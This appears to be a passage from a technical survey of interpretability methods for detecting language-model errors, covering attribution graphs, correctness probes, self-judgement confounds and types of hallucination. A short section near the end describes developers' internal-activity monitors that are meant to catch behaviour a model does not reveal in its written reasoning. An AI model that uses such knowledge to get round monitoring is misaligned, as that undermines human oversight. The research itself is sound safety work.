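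When Zhao and colleagues plotted the statistics for Llama in two dimensions, faulty steps formed a dense cluster inside the wider spread of correct ones. He and colleagues describe the reverse for code, with correct lines clustered inside the spread of faulty ones. These patterns may be misleading, because a two-dimensional plot discards a lot of information and rare cases tend to occupy less space than common ones. But if the Llama pattern is real, faulty steps in that model aren't outliers, and a score based on how unusual a computation looks would miss most of them.

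The best independent support comes from *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which drew attribution graphs for Llama-3 8B and Qwen-3 8B as they answered questions that require combining several retrieved passages. The graphs merged all the features at each token into one node. In both models, on three sets of questions, graphs for correct answers had longer paths and denser connections than graphs for incorrect answers, and relied less on a single hub. This is close to the intuitive idea of a coherent computation.

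A classifier trained on these graphs was on average 11.5 percentage points more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was right. Guo and colleagues trained and tested it separately on each set of questions, all of one general type, so the result doesn't conflict with CRV's poor transfer. The length of the explanation could also contribute to the classifier's accuracy, because every token the model writes adds a node, and a longer explanation allows longer paths.

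### Correcting an error

Zhao and colleagues used one of their graphs to repair a mistake. Llama had to evaluate (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)). It worked out 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 to get 98, ignoring the second addition, and finished with 105. CRV flagged the multiplication step. In the graph for that step, the researchers found a very active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. They reran the solution up to that point and held the feature at zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21, followed by 7 × 21 = 147, which is correct.

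The experiment shows that the feature affected what the model wrote, but it is weaker evidence that the statistics CRV relies on cause errors. Turning off a multiplication feature just before the output should make multiplication less likely whether or not multiplication is a mistake. The researchers also already knew the next step should be an addition. They report one other repair, in which they strengthened a multiplication feature, and call the work a proof of concept. A success rate over many flagged steps, including some that CRV flagged wrongly, would be more informative.

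Yuan and colleagues tried to improve accuracy by editing hidden states. They took the states from a correct solution and inserted them while the model was writing a new solution to the same problem, but accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B fell from 65% to 35%. This doesn't contradict the multiplication example, because swapping an entire hidden state is a much cruder edit than turning off one feature. The result does show that a signal can predict errors well without being useful for fixing them.

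Guo and colleagues tested their intervention on a larger scale, using 667 questions with a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages. They strengthened attention within the question in the lower layers, weakened early attention to the retrieved documents, and later strengthened the link between the question and the answer. Llama's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%.

### When errors are rare

AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so it is a poor guide to how useful a detector would be in practice. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were faulty, which is 200 in every 100,000. With a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the errors, CRV would catch 190 of those 200, but it would also flag 79% of the 99,800 correct steps, or about 79,000. A flagged step would have a 0.24% chance of being faulty, compared with 0.2% for a step picked at random.

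The table repeats the calculation for all three tasks, using the false-positive rates that Zhao and colleagues report.

| Task | Faulty steps in 100,000 | Faulty steps caught | Correct steps flagged | Flagged steps that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1,200 | 1,140 | 36,600 | 3.0% |
| Boolean logic | 200 | 190 | 79,000 | 0.24% |
| Word problems | 6,600 | 6,270 | 74,400 | 7.8% |

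Catching 95% of errors is a demanding target, and a stricter threshold for flagging steps would raise fewer false alarms. One way to account for every threshold is to average the share of flagged steps that are faulty across all detection rates. On arithmetic, this average is 29% for CRV, 6% for the best alternative and about 1% for guessing, so CRV could be useful for deciding which steps to check first. On Boolean logic, CRV's average is still only 1%.

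The rarity of errors also makes the Boolean result less certain. The test set, a fifth of about 127,000 steps, contained only around 50 faulty ones.

Guo and colleagues avoided the problem by testing on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Their accuracy figures would differ for a system that was usually right.

### Limits of the graph

An attribution graph describes a substitute for the model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the substitute, with its error nodes included, gives exactly the same output as the original only on the text for which the researchers built it. Without error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues' best substitute for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a set of prompts chosen to exclude easy cases. Even an exact match in output wouldn't guarantee that the two models compute it in the same way.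 When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged in subsequent layers.

CRV uses a separate transcoder for each layer, which captures less of the computation than the cross-layer kind that Ameisen and colleagues prefer. In their tests, 37% of the influence on the output traced back to the input text in graphs from per-layer transcoders, compared with 61% for cross-layer ones, and the rest started at error nodes. They tested a different model, so the share for Llama could be higher or lower.

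Transcoders may not be needed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". With 10 to 100 active units, TopK transcoders, the type used in CRV, did no better on this kind of measure than graphs built from the model's own most active neurons, although another type of transcoder did better. Using neurons would remove one approximation and avoid training a transcoder for every layer, for which Zhao and colleagues used 32 high-end processors. They describe CRV as a scientific instrument that is too computationally demanding for routine checking.

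Freezing attention also leaves part of the computation out of the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since developed a way to add attention patterns to the graphs. This may matter for CRV, since choosing which bracket to evaluate next could well depend on attention.

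Finally, a step can be valid and still lead to a wrong answer. In the multiplication example, Llama wrongly got 98, then added 7 to get 105. The addition is correct, but 105 isn't the value of the expression. When four of the researchers labelled about 700 steps by hand, they disagreed mostly about steps like this one that followed an earlier mistake. Zhao and colleagues therefore discarded every step after the first error in a solution. Their AUROCs measure how well CRV finds the first wrong step in a solution, not how it would rate valid steps that build on that mistake.

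## What probes for correctness measure

A trained probe only computes a weighted sum of a hidden state's values, so it takes far less computation than an attribution graph. Probes often predict correctness well, but what they detect is less clear. Researchers train them on right and wrong answers, and a probe can use any difference between the two groups, even one unrelated to truth.

### Early probes for truth

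In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They recorded a model's hidden states for true and false statements and trained a small neural network that could distinguish the two. The result is narrower than the title suggests, because a model that processes someone else's false statement isn't lying. Around the same time, researchers found a similar signal without labeled answers, using a method called contrast-consistent search.

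In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Hadas Orgad and colleagues found that probes detect errors best at the tokens that contain the answer itself. In an example from *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a reply about the capital of South Carolina begins "It is Columbia, a hub for government", and the token to probe is "Columbia". Orgad and colleagues also tested their probes on unfamiliar sets of questions. The probes generalised only slightly better than a method based on the model's output scores, according to *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026).

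### Four possible signals

If a probe gives "Canberra" a high score and "Sydney" a low one, at least four signals could explain it.

| What the probe may detect | Why it would predict correctness | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is true | This is correctness itself | Rule out the other three |
| The model's own verdict on the answer | Models endorse right answers more often than wrong ones | Use answers on which the verdict and the facts conflict |
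| How difficult the question is | Models get more hard questions wrong | Compare two answers to the same question |
| Features of the text | Length or an obscure name may go along with errors | Give the text to a classifier that has no access to hidden states |

Features of the text can have a large effect on a probe's score. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) trained a probe on an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B, with random parameters, and it still reached an AUROC of 0.625 on questions about company accounts. A probe that scores 0.70 on that task is only slightly better than this one.

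### When the model's verdict conflicts with the facts

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested whether probes track correctness or the model's own judgement of correctness. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors. Each model answered each question eight times. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each at random and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each answer. Lu then asked the model, in a separate prompt, whether it believed each answer was correct, and kept the pair only if the model gave at least 70% probability to its verdict on each answer.

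This produces four groups of answers.

| | The model endorses the answer | The model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is right** | Group A | Group B |
| **The answer is wrong** | Group C | Group D |

Correctness and self-judgement usually agree, as they do in groups A and D, so a probe could separate those groups using either signal. Groups B and C are more informative because the two signals conflict there. A probe that detects correctness should score the right but rejected answers in B above the wrong but endorsed answers in C, while one that detects self-judgement should score C above B.

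Lu computes a direction for each signal from the groups' average hidden states, written **μ**:

self-judgement direction = ½[(**μ**A − **μ**B) + (**μ**C − **μ**D)]

correctness direction = ½[(**μ**A − **μ**C) + (**μ**B − **μ**D)]

Both differences in the self-judgement formula are between answers the model endorsed and answers of equal correctness that it rejected. The differences in the correctness formula are between right and wrong answers on which the model gave the same verdict. An answer's score on a direction is the dot product of its hidden state with that direction.

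A small example shows how an ordinary correctness probe can end up following self-judgement. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. One is 3 if the model endorses the answer and −3 if it rejects it, and the other is 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The model endorses 80% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. The average right answer is then (1.8, 1) and the average wrong answer is (−1.8, −1). A probe built from the difference between these averages, (3.6, 2), gives the four groups these scores:

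- A (right, endorsed): 12.8
- B (right, rejected): −8.8
- C (wrong, endorsed): 8.8
- D (wrong, rejected): −12.8

This probe has an AUROC of 0.96 over all answers but zero on the conflicts alone, because it scores every wrong answer in C above every right answer in B.

The real models behaved similarly, though less extremely. Lu built directions from the plain difference between right and wrong answers, without using the verdicts, and tested them on the other kind of question. In all eight tests, the directions tended to rank wrong but endorsed answers above right but rejected ones, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87 for that order.

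The next table shows how well the two separate directions ranked the conflicts when Lu learned them on one kind of question and tested them on the other.

| Model | Learned on → tested on | Self-judgement direction | Correctness direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics → films | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → mathematics | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics → films | 0.82 | 0.22 |
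| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → mathematics | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics → films | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → mathematics | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Mathematics → films | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films → mathematics | 0.78 | 0.44 |

The self-judgement direction transferred in every model, but the correctness direction transferred in none. The low values in the last column show that the direction meant to isolate correctness also tracked the model's self-judgement, since noise alone would give about 0.5. Among the conflicts, the model rejected every right answer, so an AUROC of 0.22 for correctness is the same as 0.78 for self-judgement.

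The correctness direction mostly failed even on new questions of the same kind, scoring between 0.22 and 0.48 in seven of eight cases. The exception was Llama on mathematics. The method may therefore never have isolated correctness, so there may have been nothing to transfer. One possible reason is that a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how strongly the model favours it. If a model endorses right answers with an average probability of 95% and wrong answers with an average of 80%, the difference between groups A and C still contains some self-judgement.

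The gap between the two directions persisted when Lu compared answers to the same question and when he or she removed the effects of answer length and token probability. The gap also appeared on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and on TruthfulQA. In those two tests, Lu inserted the candidate answers instead of letting the model write them.

Lu chose questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and discarded uncertain verdicts. These conflicts are therefore not typical answers, and the experiment doesn't show how common they are. Because verdicts and facts usually agree, a probe that detects only self-judgement can still be useful on ordinary answers, but it will miss errors such as "Sydney" when the model endorses them. Lu also tested only differences between averages, so a probe trained for one task might find a correctness signal that this method misses.

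### Probes that see only the question

Some probes predict success before the model has written anything, when there is no answer for the model to judge. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the hidden state **h** at the last token of the question in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their direction **w** runs from the average hidden state before wrong answers to the average before right ones, and the score is

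score = (**h** − **m**) · **w** / |**w**|

where **m** is the midpoint between the two averages. They learned the direction from trivia questions and tested it on other subjects. For comparison, they trained classifiers that saw only a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Text-only classifier |
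|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| When a notable person was born | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Which country won an Olympic event | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the text-only classifier did better than the probe for five of the six models, so a high AUROC on familiar questions doesn't require hidden states. The probe did better on most other subjects, which suggests that it detects something about what the model can answer and not just the wording of the question.

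Probes for correctness measure something that resembles confidence. For Mistral-7B, the highest-scoring right answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers gave 1892 instead of 1882 as the birth year of A. A. Milne, who presumably appears often in the training text. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" tended to score even lower than questions they answered wrongly.

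The probes did little better than guessing on GSM8K, and training them on more trivia questions didn't help. They failed to transfer, since probes trained and tested on the same set of questions worked reasonably well. A direction that separates familiar from obscure subjects may have little to do with whether a model will make a mistake in a calculation. The models also got only 11–44% of the GSM8K problems right, which suggests that they wrote out little of their working.

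Probes do better on mathematics when they can read hidden states from the model's written working. According to *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), a probe for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model had an AUROC above 0.9 on AIME problems when it was trained on problems from the same set. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) examines individual steps of written reasoning. Its probes were close to chance up to about layer 15, but 80–90% accurate in the final layers. Probes trained on plain sums were up to 85% accurate on steps from GSM8K. They transferred much better than probes do from trivia to mathematics, although the sums and the steps both involve arithmetic.

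### Two pathways to truthfulness

A probe at the answer token can draw on the question, the answer or both. To find out which, Luo and colleagues tested 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of factual questions. They blocked later tokens from attending to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. They classified the signal as question-anchored if the prediction changed and answer-anchored if it didn't.

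This definition would produce two groups even if there were only one mechanism, so their other tests are stronger evidence. When they replaced the subject of the question with one from another question, question-anchored predictions changed much more often than answer-anchored ones. When they ran the model on the answer alone, answer-anchored predictions stayed almost the same.

Question-anchored signals were more common for well-known subjects, and answers with these signals were more often right. For obscure subjects, the probe depended more on the answer alone. A bare name such as "Columbia" is neither right nor wrong without a question, so a probe that gives the same prediction when the question is removed must be relying on something that only correlates with correctness, such as how familiar the name is. A longer answer, however, may contain a claim that is true or false by itself.

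Treating the two cases differently improved detection. A second probe predicted which kind of signal applied, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93 on three of the models. Luo and colleagues used its output to adjust how strongly the answer attends to the question before they ran the correctness probe. This raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.09 on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, at most from 0.70 to 0.79. The mixture of signals may also help explain why probes often transfer poorly, since a new set of questions can have a different share of obscure subjects.

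### What hidden states add to outside information

A probe can have a high AUROC and still add little to what someone could learn without access to the model's hidden states. Li and colleagues measured this on cybersecurity questions, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They combined five kinds of outside information: the answer chosen, its form, its text, the prompt, and signals such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. Then they added a prediction from hidden states and calculated

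gain = AUROC(outside information and hidden states) − AUROC(outside information)

In the open-recall task, a model received the description of a hacking technique or software weakness and had to give its catalogue number. The other task was multiple choice. Li and colleagues summarise the gains as about 0.004 on open recall and 0.039 on multiple choice, but the results differed between models.

| Task | Model | Outside information | Hidden states | Both | Gain |
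|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open recall | Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.002 |
| Open recall | Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen | 0.8221 | 0.8292 | 0.8498 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice | Llama | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.039 |

The gains on open recall were tiny partly because there was little room for improvement. Li and colleagues counted an answer as wrong only if it contained a number that doesn't exist in the catalogue. For Qwen, a classifier given only the numbers already had an AUROC of 0.983, and the same numbers could appear in both its training and test data. We can therefore infer little from this result about open questions in general.

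For Llama, ranking answers by the outside information alone puts 2.9% of pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order on open recall, and 23.1% on multiple choice. Adding hidden states reduced the number of misordered pairs by 14–17% in all four rows of the table. By this measure, hidden states gave a similar, modest improvement on both tasks.

The gain also depends on how well researchers use the outside information. Llama usually explained its choice. When Li and colleagues left that explanation out of the comparison, the gain on multiple choice rose from 0.039 to 0.060. Removing token probabilities and agreement between samples also increased the gain, but only because it weakened the comparison.

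### Confident errors in financial questions

Wang's results are more favourable to probes. Wang asked Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to calculate figures from excerpts of company filings, and classified an answer as confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. On FinQA, a set of questions written by financial analysts, 15–23% of confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

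The table gives AUROCs for those confident answers. The output signals are the model's judgement of its own answer and three measures of token probability.

| Model | Best output signal | Output signals combined | Probe before the answer | Probe over the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

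The probe's advantage was largest when a model used the right figures but calculated the wrong value or got the sign wrong. If staff could review only 20% of Qwen's answers, they would catch 45% of the errors by choosing answers with the probe's ranking, compared with 38% using the combined output signals and 20% choosing at random.

Most of the advantage was present before the model started its answer, so that part can't come from checking the calculation. Wang did not test a classifier that reads the text, whereas the outside information in Li and colleagues' comparison included the whole prompt. A text classifier might match some of the probe's advantage on FinQA too, for example by recognising types of calculation that the model often gets wrong.

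The advantage was also specific to the task. On TAT-QA, a second set of financial questions, the probe led the best output signal by 0.06 to 0.12, but each model made only 44 to 74 confident errors, too few to establish that the lead was real. Training the probe on one set and testing it on the other lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16. A company that wanted to use such a probe would need graded answers to its own kind of question.

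### Two answers to the same question

If a probe has to choose between two answers to the same question, the question's difficulty can't explain the probe's success. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, ran this test on Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times, and Ouro-RLTT passes it through 48 layers four times. The questions were logic puzzles in which the model had to classify a statement as true, false or unknown.

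Kirin's original test used everything the model wrote before its final answer line. But in one set, 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could have been checking a finished answer. The new test uses only the first 48 tokens and leaves out answers that already state a conclusion.

On the first set of puzzles, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. Much of that lead disappeared on a second set of 1,164 puzzles, where Kirin also accounted for features of the question such as its length and number of reasoning steps. There, the AUROC was 0.683 for the probe alone and 0.681 for token probabilities combined with these features. Combining all of them raised it to 0.734, but the gain of about 0.05 was too uncertain to rule out zero.

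When Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it was detecting something other than the puzzle's difficulty. But a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so the signal was also present in the text.

The signal may not reflect truth, either. The probe chose correctly in 76% of pairs where the model would go on to state the wrong answer sooner than the right one, but in only 52% of the others. Kirin suggests that the model may be moving quickly towards a wrong answer, which would show early in the reasoning. The results on GSM8K (53%) and on another version of Ouro (57%) were too uncertain to distinguish from guessing. Kirin also tried several ways of using the signal to improve the model's answers, but none worked.

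### Errors that stated confidence misses

A probe can detect an error in the text almost perfectly without predicting whether the final answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in arithmetic problems with two to four steps, for example by making a number ten times too large. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

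One probe distinguished problems with a planted error from problems without one with an AUROC above 0.98. It also worked on types of error it had not seen in training. The models' stated confidence was almost no help in detecting errors. It clustered at the two ends of the scale, and answers at either end were wrong about equally often.

Among the problems with a planted error, however, the same probe performed close to chance at predicting whether the model would recover. Detecting a wrong number in the text is evidently different from predicting what the model will do with it. This makes the probe hard to use for deciding when the model should recheck its work. When the program told the model to recheck after the probe detected an error, right answers became wrong about as often as wrong answers became right. It was safer to generate several versions of the next step and keep the one with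 the lowest error score. With Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four answers, which is a small number, and made no right answers wrong.

### How far developers rely on internal monitors

Wang notes that companies already use probes in safety systems to screen production traffic for misuse rather than factual errors.

According to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the interpretability team at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to safety work that could produce benefits within about 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

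One reason is that written reasoning may become a less complete record of how models reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Anthropic's newer monitors build on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and the company runs some of them in production. They are mainly meant to catch unwanted behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its writing, not to predict whether an answer is correct. Lindsey reports that the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence even for that purpose.

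## Confident errors

A model can give a wrong answer confidently by recalling a real association that doesn't answer the question, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. It can also favour a wrong answer even though it gives the right one under a different prompt.

### Obama and Chicago

A hallucination is a factually wrong answer presented as fact. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, use Barack Obama to show how a true association can produce one. Text about Obama often mentions Chicago. In their example, this link supports a true sentence about where Obama studied and a false one about where he was born, which was Honolulu. (Obama actually taught in Chicago and studied elsewhere, so a sentence about where he worked would be a better example.)

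An associated hallucination is an error driven by a strong association with the subject. An unassociated hallucination has no such link. For example, a model that knows nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston might guess that she was born in Portland.

The experiment itself asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. To sort the errors, the researchers stopped later tokens from attending to the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

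JS = ½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*)

where *P* and *Q* are the probabilities before and after the block, *M* is their average, and KL(*P*, *M*) is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*m*) over all tokens. If "Chicago" falls from 0.80 to 0.10 without access to the name, and we treat all other tokens as one, the divergence is 0.28. If "Portland" falls from 0.10 to 0.08, it is only 0.0006.

The threshold was the average divergence for right answers. An error above it counted as associated, and any other error as unassociated.

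| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, but they were more common for famous people. For the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated ones. For those with the most views, 52% were correct, 14% were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated ones, so associated hallucinations made up 29% of the errors. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, they will see more of these errors than the overall counts suggest.

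### How much similarity the sorting builds in

Cheang and colleagues argue that associated hallucinations come from the same process as correct recall. Part of the resemblance comes from their method. They selected errors that depend heavily on attention to the name, so, as they acknowledge, it is unsurprising that this attention matters as much for these errors as for correct answers.

The sorting may also select for confidence. An answer that starts at 0.80 can fall further than one that starts at 0.10, so errors with a large divergence are probably more confident than average. That would make them harder to distinguish from correct answers by confidence, regardless of what caused them.

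As a check, the researchers corrupted the hidden states of the name and, separately, those of the last token in the prompt. Each change had a large effect on correct answers and associated hallucinations, and a smaller effect on unassociated hallucinations. The researchers describe this as independent validation, but information in the name's hidden states can only reach the answer through attention, which the sorting had already tested.

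Two other checks are less closely tied to the sorting rule. The first is the size of the name's hidden states, which was nearly the same for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but about 5% smaller in the middle layers for unassociated hallucinations. The second is how similar the last token's hidden states are within each group. At layer 25 of Llama's 32, their average cosine similarity was about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, but about 0.5 for unassociated ones. Unassociated hallucinations therefore form a cluster, while associated ones are scattered among the correct answers.

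The computation behind an associated hallucination therefore looks coherent in its structure. As in correct recall, information about the person builds up in the early layers, moves to the end of the prompt in the middle layers, and produces an answer in the upper layers. The experiment did not measure layer agreement.

### Detecting and refusing these errors

The table shows how well several signals separated each type of error from Llama's correct answers, measured by AUROC. The first three signals are probes, which the researchers trained separately for each type of error.

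| Signal | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement between five runs | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Run agreement did better than token probability on associated hallucinations, but neither would make a reliable filter. The best probe reached 0.69, so the hidden states contain some information that token probability lacks. At one threshold, that probe caught 60% of associated hallucinations but also flagged 32% of correct answers. For unassociated hallucinations, it caught 87% and flagged 7.5% of correct answers.

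A filter that removed every unassociated hallucination and nothing else would raise the accuracy of Llama's remaining answers from 29% to 71%. Nearly three in ten of those answers would still be wrong, and these errors would be the ones that look most like correct recall.

Cheang and colleagues also tried training Llama to refuse questions it would get wrong, using 1,000 errors with a refusal as the target and 1,000 correct answers for the model to keep. Llama then refused 82% of new questions that led to the same type of error when it was trained on unassociated hallucinations, but only 33% when it was trained on associated ones.

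The model trained on unassociated hallucinations also refused 28% of associated ones, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. It seems to have learned to refuse questions about unfamiliar people rather than questions it is likely to get wrong.

### Familiar names and the default refusal

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, that would produce this pattern. The researchers used attribution graphs to examine how the model handles names and found a group of features that is active by default and leads it to say it doesn't have enough information.

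Features for familiar names can suppress this default refusal. They become active when someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, and Claude answers "basketball". The name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them strongly enough, so Claude declines to answer. When the researchers artificially turned on the "known answer" features, Claude replied quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

The same thing can happen without intervention if Claude recognises a name but doesn't know the requested fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous image recognition paper that other people wrote. The familiarity features were active, though less so than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer.

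Familiarity explains why Claude answered at all, and it probably chose that title by association, since Karpathy and the paper are both well known in the same field. The invented answer is therefore much like an associated hallucination. The Llama model in the previous experiment was a base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, so it wouldn't have had Claude's default refusal until the researchers trained it to refuse.

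Earlier work supports the idea that models learn to recognise familiar subjects before they learn to refuse. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions in a base model's hidden states that represent whether it recognises a person or film. Editing the chat version along these directions made it refuse questions about familiar subjects or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The directions also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about a subject to the end of the prompt, the same route that Cheang and colleagues blocked.

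In the Karpathy case, the structure was orderly in that each group of features had its usual effect. The error arose because a familiar name is an imperfect sign that the model knows the answer. These graphs don't show whether the layers or repeated runs would have agreed, or how many of Claude's errors arise this way. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

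### Testing whether the model knows the answer

A language model may answer a question wrongly because it never learned the fact, or despite being able to recall it. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separate these cases by testing each model's knowledge before looking for errors. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on two sets of trivia-style questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

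Each model answered every question six times, after seeing three example questions with answers. One reply used the most probable token at each step, and the other five used random sampling. The researchers counted a model as knowing the answer if all six replies matched the reference answer, and as lacking that knowledge if none did. They left out the remaining 3% to 5% of questions.

They then asked the known questions again with different instructions and one example instead of three. Some prompts gave the model a persona or contained typing errors, but others were ordinary requests for accurate answers. In one case, Llama first gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and "meticulously accurate". Overall, 4–14% of the answers were now wrong, depending on the model, questions and prompt. Some of these errors could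 be due to having fewer examples rather than to the new instructions.

Combining knowledge with certainty gives four categories of error.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **The model can give the right answer** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **The model can't give the right answer** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

A model shows certainty misalignment if, for example, it correctly names Australia's capital as "Canberra" six times out of six, but answers "Sydney" with high certainty after its instructions change. If it had never answered "Canberra", "Sydney" would be an uninformed guess. An associated hallucination could be either kind of error, because Cheang and colleagues didn't test whether the model could give the right answer under another prompt.

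Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token, its lead over the next most probable token, and semantic entropy, where a low value means high certainty. For each measure, they chose the threshold *t* that minimises

(wrong answers with certainty above *t*) + (right answers with certainty below *t*)

using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. For example, suppose that a threshold of 0.6 leaves 25 of 100 wrong answers above it and 20 of 100 right answers below it, for a total of 45. If a threshold of 0.8 leaves 15 wrong answers above and 40 right ones below, the total is 55, so the rule prefers 0.6. Certainty misalignment would then be 25% of the errors. With the stricter threshold, it would be 15%.

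### The steering check

Passing or failing six attempts is only indirect evidence of what a model knows. To check their classification, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which edits hidden states while the model is answering. They averaged the states behind right answers (**r**) and wrong ones (**w**), then changed each new state **h** to

**h** + *α*(**r** − **w**)

where *α* sets the strength of the edit. They applied this to the 48 attention heads that best distinguished right from wrong answers. Steering adds no facts from outside, so it should mainly help where the model already has the answer.

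On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13–21% of errors on questions the models knew, compared with 5–7% on questions they seemed not to know. This supports the distinction, although we would expect a gap when one group consists of questions the model has just answered correctly six times. Steering also left most errors on known questions uncorrected. The successes in the other group could be lucky guesses, or facts the model knew but had failed to produce in six attempts.

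### How common certainty misalignment is

Certainty misalignment accounted for between 9% and 43% of errors on questions that the models knew, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. It is a much smaller share of all answers to those questions. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, about 9% of answers to known questions were wrong under realistic prompts, and the model was certain in 40% of those cases, measured by first-token probability. So roughly 3.6% of its answers to known questions were confident errors. With semantic entropy as the measure, the figure is about 1.8%. (These are approximate because the two percentages come from slightly different sets of prompts.)

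These errors are coherent by only some measures. Those with low semantic entropy have high run agreement under the same prompt. Layer agreement may also be high, since Jiang and colleagues found that wrong answers to known facts usually appeared early and persisted when read through the tuned lens. But the model is inconsistent across prompts by definition, because it answers one correctly and another incorrectly.

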